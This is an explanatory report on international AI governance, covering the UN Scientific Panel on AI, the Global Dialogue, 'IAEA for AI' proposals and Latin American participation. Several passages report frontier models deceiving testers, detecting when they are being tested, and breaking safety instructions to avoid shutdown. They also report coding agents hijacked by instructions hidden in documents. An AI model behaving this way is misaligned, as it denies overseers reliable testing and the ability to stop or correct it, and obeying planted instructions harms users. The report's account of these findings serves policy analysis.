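# International bodies for AI governance and how regional councils, especially in Latin America and the Caribbean, could connect to them

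## What an international AI body could do

An international AI body is an organisation through which governments jointly study, discuss or regulate artificial intelligence. The United Nations has two. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts who write a yearly assessment, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Neither can set binding rules or inspect anyone. Scholars, company executives and former heads of state have asked for a body that could do both, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others have proposed research centres, funds or clubs of like-minded states. These proposals differ so much that it helps to ask what work each body would do and what it could oblige a state to do.

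### Why states might want one

The usual argument for an international AI body starts with harm that crosses borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, pointed to AI systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and help produce cyberweapons. A country that regulates its own developers strictly can still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere without safeguards. Competition makes this worse, because a government that expects a strategic advantage from AI has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. The concern was later raised at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026, where the UN Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told delegates that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) had deceived humans in tests and recognised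 when they were being tested (Johnson, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

Ho and colleagues expected that developers might refuse to export powerful AI systems to countries whose regulation was unsuitable or inconsistent with other countries' rules, which would slow the spread of useful technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said in Geneva that "a patchwork of incompatible rules" raises costs and protects no one.

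An international body could also address unequal access to computing power. Training a large model takes many GPUs, the specialised chips that supply most of AI's computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres whose capacity customers can rent), and 30 of those offer GPUs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

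Many of the same countries have had little say in the rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Guterres convened, tallied participation in seven AI initiatives outside the UN for its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The initiatives included the OECD's AI Principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every one. Another 118 had joined none, including 25 of the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean.

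These motives can call for different institutions. A government that fears catastrophic misuse may want inspectors, while one without GPUs may care far more about getting them. Ho and colleagues judged that monitoring compliance would not help spread beneficial technology or harmonise regulation. They were sure of its value only for managing geopolitical rivalry, where each side has an incentive to undercut the other's commitments.

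None of this requires a new organisation. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed the alternatives. A large jurisdiction can regulate AI at home in ways that also affect other countries, as European Union law often does. Governments can also apply existing international law to AI or widen the mandates of existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos warned that recent trends push states towards the last two options and away from creating new organisations. Anyone proposing a new agency therefore has to explain why an existing one could not do the job.

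### Five functions

Most of the work that people want from an international AI body falls under five functions, and each has a working example outside AI.

*Assessing the science* means experts gather existing research and report what they agree on, what they dispute and what nobody yet knows. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for the climate. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

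*Hosting discussion* gives governments a regular place to compare policies and find where they could agree. In climate policy, that place is the annual UN Climate Change Conference, where negotiators use the IPCC's findings. The IPCC is separate from the conference, which partly protects its science from the negotiations.

*Setting standards* means writing down what a developer or a national regulator must do for a system to count as safe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this for aircraft. Experts from industry and government draft the standards and national authorities apply them, so a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit.

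*Verifying compliance* means that someone else checks whether a state or company does what it has promised. The IAEA, for example, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

*Spreading benefits* covers money, computing power, training and access to AI models for countries that lack them. A parallel in health is Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, a public-private partnership that funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with pharmaceutical companies for vaccination in low-income countries. Ho and colleagues saw that the parallel is limited, because the most capable AI models are useful for attack as well as for medicine, and distributing them widely may also spread the danger.

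A single organisation can combine several functions, and the combination sometimes persuades states to join. Under the IAEA's founding bargain, countries gained a share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in exchange for guaranteeing that they would not use it to make weapons.

### Two early classifications

In separate 2023 papers, Ho and colleagues described four idealised institutions, and Maas and Villalobos grouped 49 proposals into seven models. The table compares both classifications with the five functions.

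| Function | Ho and colleagues: four models | Maas and Villalobos: seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
| Host discussion | No separate model | Political consensus-building and norm-setting |
| Set standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation |
| Verify compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization (possibly) | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
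| Spread benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access |
| Outside the five | AI Safety Project | International joint research; stabilization and emergency response |

The categories do not always match. Maas and Villalobos included some monitoring under both policy coordination and enforcement, and gave the IAEA as an example of both. Ho and colleagues put standards and monitoring in one organisation but were confident only about the standards. They thought states would be harder to persuade the more intrusive the monitoring was.

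The last row covers safety research and emergency response. The AI Safety Project would be a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, where leading researchers would use pooled computing power to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues worried that companies might not grant access to their best models, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them. Emergency response, as Maas and Villalobos describe it, includes early warning and coordination once a dangerous system is in use. They suspected that international organisations would often be too slow for it.

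Both papers were written before the UN had either of its present AI bodies. Ho and colleagues did not claim their grouping was the best, and left open whether existing organisations could take on the roles. Maas and Villalobos concluded that most of the proposals they read were vague about what an institution would need in order to work.

### What each legal form can oblige a state to do

Two bodies with the same function can have very different powers, depending on how states create them.

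The lightest form is a body created by a resolution of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. The Assembly can create a body and instruct UN staff, but on a subject like AI it can only make recommendations to governments. In resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly "establishes" the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, "requests" the Secretary-General to propose the experts, and "encourages" states to contribute money. It uses "requires" only for candidates to the UN Panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest. No government has to hand over data, change a law or respond to a finding. The Assembly can reconsider the mandate of both bodies at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

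A treaty organisation can demand much more, though only of the states that join. By the Advisory Body's count in 2024, 182 states had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and a state that breaks its agreement may face action by the UN Security Council. ICAO's standards, by contrast, matter in practice because countries can close their airspace to flights from places that fail to meet them. Treaties also take time. The IAEA dates from 1957, and states were still expanding its verification powers in 1997. The UN has barely begun this process for AI. The Advisory Body listed 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that dealt specifically with AI, and none of them was binding.

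A body's legal form alone is a poor guide to its influence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is an informal club with no treaty behind it. Its members agree on recommendations and review one another's performance, and a bad review damages a country's reputation. International law does not oblige any state to follow the recommendations, but many states that are not full members adopt them because they see an advantage in doing so. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty, but it still has no verification system because negotiations over one failed. However, an informal club cannot easily give a fair hearing to outsiders, who live with rules they had no part in writing.

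None of the three forms normally binds companies directly. A government first has to turn the international commitment into domestic law. This step matters a good deal in AI because private companies build most of the leading models.

### From the "IAEA for AI" to resolution 79/325

Academic papers had discussed a nuclear-style agency for AI before the idea made headlines in May 2023. That month, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted governments to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty for an "International AI Safety Agency". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models appear to dominate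 proposals about catastrophic risk and international security.

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" have differed widely. Among those that Maas and Villalobos collected, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's agency would have a limited agenda and a graduated approach to enforcement, while Turchin and colleagues imagined a control agency "functionally equivalent to a world government". General support for an "IAEA for AI" is therefore weak evidence of which kind of agency someone wants.

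UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' page on *Governing AI for Humanity*. In September 2024 the members recommended seven measures: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

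They did not recommend an agency. In their view, nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They said their answer might change with the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or any sign of "superintelligence". An agency might then write safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations.

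This position is a little uncomfortable, as the members partly admitted. They wrote that governments that waited for a threat to appear might respond "too late", and suggested that the scientific panel could monitor for threats in the meantime. In June 2026 the UN Panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either "on its own" or through people who deliberately misuse it. The possibility of AI doing such harm on its own comes close to the Advisory Body's first condition. Three months later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", so the debate over stronger powers is open again.

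Governments moved faster on the milder recommendations. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024) without a vote. One of its annexes, the *Global Digital Compact*, is a political agreement with five objectives. The last is to strengthen the international governance of AI. In the Compact, member states committed to creating a scientific panel and starting a global dialogue on AI.

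The details took another eleven months, until the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote, on 26 August 2025. Both bodies were more limited than the Advisory Body had wanted. It had proposed two dialogues a year, but the Assembly agreed to one, lasting at most two days. The Advisory Body had also asked for quarterly research digests and special reports on emerging issues. The resolution provides for a single annual report, with thematic briefs if the UN Panel thinks them necessary. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources rather than through a new AI office, and it limited their work to non-military AI.

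### Which functions states have filled

The UN now carries out assessment through the UN Panel and discussion through the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, and their terms run to February 2029, according to Minkara (2026). The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. These two functions require the least from governments, which is probably why they came first.

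International organisations already do part of the work of setting AI standards. By June 2024 the main technical standards organisations had adopted 117 standards related to AI, up from 101 at the end of 2023. But the Advisory Body noted that these organisations had not agreed on definitions of even basic terms such as "safety" and "fairness". No international body can make a safety standard for frontier models binding worldwide, and no international inspectorate verifies that AI developers, or the governments that regulate them, have done what they promised.

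Benefit-sharing has started on a small scale. Guterres announced in July 2026 that more than 20 countries backed a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building. He told the same meeting that public support for AI capacity in developing countries was still "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure. The Advisory Body had estimated that a global fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, to give every country a basic minimum of talent, data and computing power.

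## How the UN Panel assesses the science of AI

The UN Panel's members work from existing research and do not test models or run experiments for the UN. Their mandate also does not include giving advice, so they can describe a risk but cannot tell a government which law to pass. The Panel can influence only governments that trust it, and that trust depends a good deal on how its members were chosen and whose evidence they use.

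### Choosing 40 experts

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to look for candidates through an open call with published criteria and recommend a list of 40, balanced by geography and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Governments could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give these nominations "due consideration", but no country has a reserved seat. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

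The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and offered no pay. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. That is about 65 for every seat. Three bodies in the UN system, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office, reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

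Candidates for the Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not say who should check the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member with a conflict must step aside.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the Panel's members by country. They fall into the UN's five regional groups as follows.

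| UN regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
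| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The Panel's four members from Latin America and the Caribbean are Teresa Ludermir (Brazil), Loreto Bravo (Chile), Carlos Coello Coello (Mexico) and Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis). They hold a tenth of the seats, while the region's 33 states make up about 17% of the UN's membership. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men.

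### The appointment vote

The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

The US delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reported two other American objections: that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies on AI, and that the selection of the Panel's members had not been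 transparent.

The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with its mandate. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN published its selection criteria and named its reviewers, but UN bodies reviewed the candidates and the Secretary-General drew up the final list. Two Americans nevertheless serve on the Panel, because members do not represent their governments.

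Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly voted on all 40 experts as a single list.

The UN's summary of the meeting records no explanation from Paraguay for its vote, which set it apart from several Latin American governments that had put work into the process. Costa Rica and Spain had steered the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and El Salvador was co-chairing the first Global Dialogue with Estonia. Mexico praised the balance of the Secretary-General's list. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The Group of 77 (2026) had wanted an open, merit-based and regionally diverse selection, and it welcomed the list.

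Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures.

### Writing the first report

The resolution contains little detail on how the Panel should work. Members elect a co-chair from a developed country, another from a developing one, and as many as three vice-chairs. Members may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue.

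At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. That left about four months before the Global Dialogue. Bengio described the process to the Assembly on 19 June, in a session recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members formed seven working groups:

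- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and chose where to contribute. Any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the text. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the Panel added a small editorial group, which settled urgent questions and kept the drafts consistent. It included at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members had two or three meetings a week. That is a heavy load for an unpaid post, and it probably suits people whose employers can spare them.

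UN staff organised the meetings, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the Panel on matters of content. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

The published text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that seeking agreement among 40 people makes a text more moderate, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her account helps readers interpret the report's warnings, but they cannot tell which stronger claims the members considered and dropped.

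### What the preliminary report found

The Panel released the report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI, leaves out military uses and does not try to cover every opportunity and risk. The members worked from published research, and the reference list has 386 entries.

Their main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. But the members doubted that regulators could judge from test scores whether a model is safe. A model may have memorised answers that leaked into its training data. Many tests have become too easy to show which of two very capable models is better. The models that Bengio described in Geneva, which deceive people and detect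 when they are being tested, could hide a dangerous ability until the test is over. Companies also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and governments mostly see the results that companies choose to share.

The members described this as an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, they may have missed the chance to prevent the harm.

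AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, make the problem harder. The Panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and noted laboratory tests in which AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also take control of agents. Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code repositories got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

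The members used cybersecurity as an example of a skill that helps both attackers and defenders. In the spring of 2026, an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025. With help from advanced models, it fixed 423 in April 2026. The developers restricted access to these models, so private companies decided which defenders could use them first.

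The report is fairly positive about AI built for a specific task, provided that people and institutions are ready for it. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and an existing care network made sure that patients got treatment. An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows how much design can matter. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, a harm that the guided hints reduced.

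The evidence on jobs conflicts. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel's members took this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

The Panel was more confident about who controls the technology. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies developed 91% of notable models. Governments, companies and international bodies have produced more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to ethics codes, but rarely check whether these work.

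### What it says about poorer regions

The Panel argued that poorer countries lack more than access to AI. A country that rents foreign models and cloud services can use AI without being able to inspect it, adapt it fully or influence its safeguards. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Many rich countries also lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so the gap is not simply between North and South.

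Language is the clearest example. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise their models for a small fraction of them. They could already include over 1,000 more, which have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, so a model that passes a safety test in English may be unsafe in other languages.

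The research itself has a similar bias, since most economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. For Latin America, the Panel cited work by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, which found that exposure to generative AI is concentrated among urban, educated workers in formal employment. This provides little information about the informal workers who make up much of the region's labour force, a gap that researchers in the region are well placed to fill.

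The members mentioned remedies such as national and regional AI safety institutes, joint doctoral programmes and coalitions of countries that pool data, computing power and talent. They also thought the global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General might help. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* disputed part of this, arguing that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models, so added capacity may not give it control. The Panel had made much the same point about dependence, so its emphasis on attracting private investment looks incomplete.

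### Gaps and timetable

The members listed several questions they could not answer with confidence. They do not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how AI will affect overall employment. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but the size of that risk is poorly understood. Nobody measures AI's use of energy and water in a standard way. Evidence on whether governance instruments work is "thin", although the Panel is meant to inform governments that are choosing between them.

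Bengio told the Assembly that there had not been time for a comprehensive assessment. The UN had announced an annual report for July 2026, but the first one is now due in 2027. The second Global Dialogue, in May, is the natural place to present it. Until then the Panel plans short thematic briefs, possibly on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It may also set up a way to consult outside experts.

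Governments may have seen only one preliminary report, one full report and a few briefs by the time the Assembly begins reviewing the mandate, in the session that opens in September 2027.

### Comparison with the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have far less control over the UN Panel's text than over the IPCC's, though people often describe the Panel as an IPCC for AI. The Panel is more like the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and which Bengio also chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to each of the report's two main editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations.

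| | UN Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text? | The members | Governments approve the summary for policymakers | The chair and the expert authors |
| How long is a cycle? | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years | About one year, with shorter updates |
| Does the text bind governments? | No | No | No |

In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Oweke noted in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Approving a summary makes it harder for a government to dispute the findings later, because its own delegates accepted the wording, but does not oblige it to cut its emissions.

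The UN Panel gives up that advantage in exchange for speed and independence. Delegates cannot strike out sentences they dislike, but governments have not accepted the text and can ignore it with little consequence. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) described the new UN arrangements as "mostly powerless", but said they could set important agendas if the UN implements them well.

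A plenary of member governments sets the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, but the UN Panel has to write its own. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution.

### Speed and overlap

Even a yearly report may be too slow for AI. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. In July, the preliminary report gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam. By November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2%. That model used tools, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but a government official relying on the July figure would have had outdated information.

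The UN says regular assessments will help governments anticipate risks, and the thematic briefs let the Panel react between reports. Before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a faster schedule, in which each working group would publish a report and then an update six months later, with special reports on urgent topics. Nothing in the resolution prevents the Panel from issuing briefs that often, but doing so would weaken review, since Oweke expects briefs to receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Speed also matters less for some subjects, because a finding about languages or schools will probably stay useful for longer than an AI model's test score.

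The charge that the UN Panel duplicates existing work is partly right about safety. The Panel cited the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report at least seven times, including as its source for the evidence dilemma. The UN's claim that the Panel fills a gap no existing body addresses is therefore too strong. Bengio leads both projects, so the two teams can avoid repeating each other's work. But governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation, because they share a chair and some evidence.

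The argument for having both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel is that the Panel covers more subjects and answers to the General Assembly, where the 118 countries outside the earlier AI initiatives can vote. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose AI, its risks and how to manage them. The Panel also covers farming, education, languages and children's rights, which may matter more to a ministry in a country that builds no frontier models.

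### Independence from governments and companies

Some critics think the Panel is too close to governments, while others wanted governments to have a larger role. Oweke recalled that developing countries asked during the negotiations for a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel, and for more say over nominations. Rich countries firmly opposed any such channel.

The Panel's findings are fairly well protected from politics, because members have promised not to take instructions from any government and no government signs off on them. Politics can still influence the Panel through its budget, which depends on voluntary contributions, and through the 2027 review, when the Assembly can decline to renew it. The preliminary report acknowledges donations from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund.

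Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that naming donors was not enough. The report did not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or include declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea. Elsewhere, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence.

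Ahmed (2026) raised the issue again in September, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Oweke had separately counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Such ties are a good reason to publish each member's interests, along with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion, though they do not show that anyone changed a finding.

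Tucker and colleagues also wanted the Panel to show where its members disagree. The Panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists differ, but the preliminary report shows few signs of dispute among the 40 members. The report also doesn't explain why it gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which Tucker and colleagues noticed were research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Publishing a method for choosing topics and recording minority views would address much of this criticism, and is close to what Britain asked for in February.

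The Panel's reliance on company data will be harder to fix. The Panel warned that developers largely assess their own models, but it also used developers' evidence. Its account of AI in cybersecurity, for example, cited publications by Anthropic and Mozilla. Tucker and colleagues raised the same objection to the figures on task length, but it is weaker there because those figures come from METR, an independent evaluator.

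The Panel could hardly leave out company evidence, because its job is to synthesise existing research and the developer may be the only one with results for the newest models. But it could state beside each major claim who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the company has checked it. The members also called for independent testing, as is done for medicines and aircraft, and for trusted evaluators to get deeper access to closed models. The Panel can't compel companies to give that access, so it will have to rely on governments to require it or companies to agree to it.

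## How governments discuss AI at the UN Global Dialogue

Governments can discuss the UN Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue, but they do not have to act on anything they hear. The only document the meeting must produce is a summary, which two diplomats write and no government has to approve.

### The mandate

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation on AI and share "best practices and lessons learned". It listed seven subjects:

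- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

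The Dialogue's wider aim is to help countries meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to narrow digital divides. Delegates can raise the danger of losing control of frontier AI, but the General Assembly designed the forum mainly to support development.

The Dialogue cannot negotiate binding rules, give orders to a state or company, or fund programmes. The Assembly asked governments, companies and foundations to help pay the travel costs of participants from developing countries. The UN Climate Change Conference is much more powerful because it is based on a treaty. Its members can adopt decisions and negotiate further agreements, as they did in Paris in 2015.

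The President of the General Assembly appoints two new co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the Co-Chairs' Summary. The summary does not need governments' approval, so delegations cannot veto any of its wording, and governments have not committed themselves to what it says.

### Preparing the first session

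The process opened with a high-level meeting in September 2025. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, led the preparations for the first session. On 18 March 2026 they wrote to interested organisations to ask which themes to cover, how to structure the meeting and what would make it a success.

In one reply, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, set an ambitious goal for the two-day meeting. Its *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) defined success as progress on a global agenda that would make regulation more coherent, widen access to AI and its benefits, and help development in the global South.

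Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, praised the consultations in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The consultations took place online, in person and in writing. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Aneja and Gupta also liked that the co-chairs had asked what the Dialogue could add to existing initiatives instead of taking its value for granted. But they could not tell how far the suggestions would influence the result.

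In January, New York University's Center on International Cooperation warned against letting the meeting become "two days of scripted national statements" in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs planned four thematic sessions alongside the plenaries: AI's opportunities and implications, gaps in access and capacity, safety and interoperability, and human rights. In May, they invited governments and other participants to apply to co-chair these sessions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

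### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Co-Chairs' Summary lists more than 3,000 participants, with over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts differ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of over 4,200. Turnout was high by any of these counts, given that only 121 states had voted on the Panel's members in February.

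The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel an hour on the first morning to present its preliminary report. Two hours of government speeches followed, then an hour for a wider group of participants. In the afternoon, the sessions on opportunities and on capacity gaps ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

The thematic sessions began with a discussion, and then governments and others who had signed up in advance could speak. The organisers hoped to collect practical ideas and possible priority actions for the Summary, according to a United Nations transcript.

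Rebecca Finlay, co-chair of the safety session on the second day, recalled that Secretary-General Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to another United Nations transcript.

Costa Rica made a more modest proposal, for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explained that this could involve shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. A regulator in one country could then understand an incident report from another, even if the two countries disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. This work suits a forum without legal powers, though national regulators and standards organisations would have to do most of it.

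The last working session was a 90-minute plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Chatham House used the phrase for a new approach in which the UN would connect existing initiatives and smaller coalitions without becoming a regulator. Some coalitions might pool computing power, while others might work on a narrow problem such as detecting deepfakes. Chatham House expected this approach to be most useful to countries outside the US-China rivalry, since it could bind neither power. It also warned that the approach could fragment AI governance further if managed badly.

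### Agreement and disagreement in the Co-Chairs' Summary

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page Summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". The second is that countries need investment and cooperation to close gaps in computing power, data and skills.

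The third area is human rights, especially the protection of children, which "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". On the fourth, the co-chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and that the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Most governments could accept all of this without changing a law, but they disagree on questions closer to the decisions they would have to make. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Creating a stronger international body would require settling what it covers, which problems come first and what kind of institution it is.

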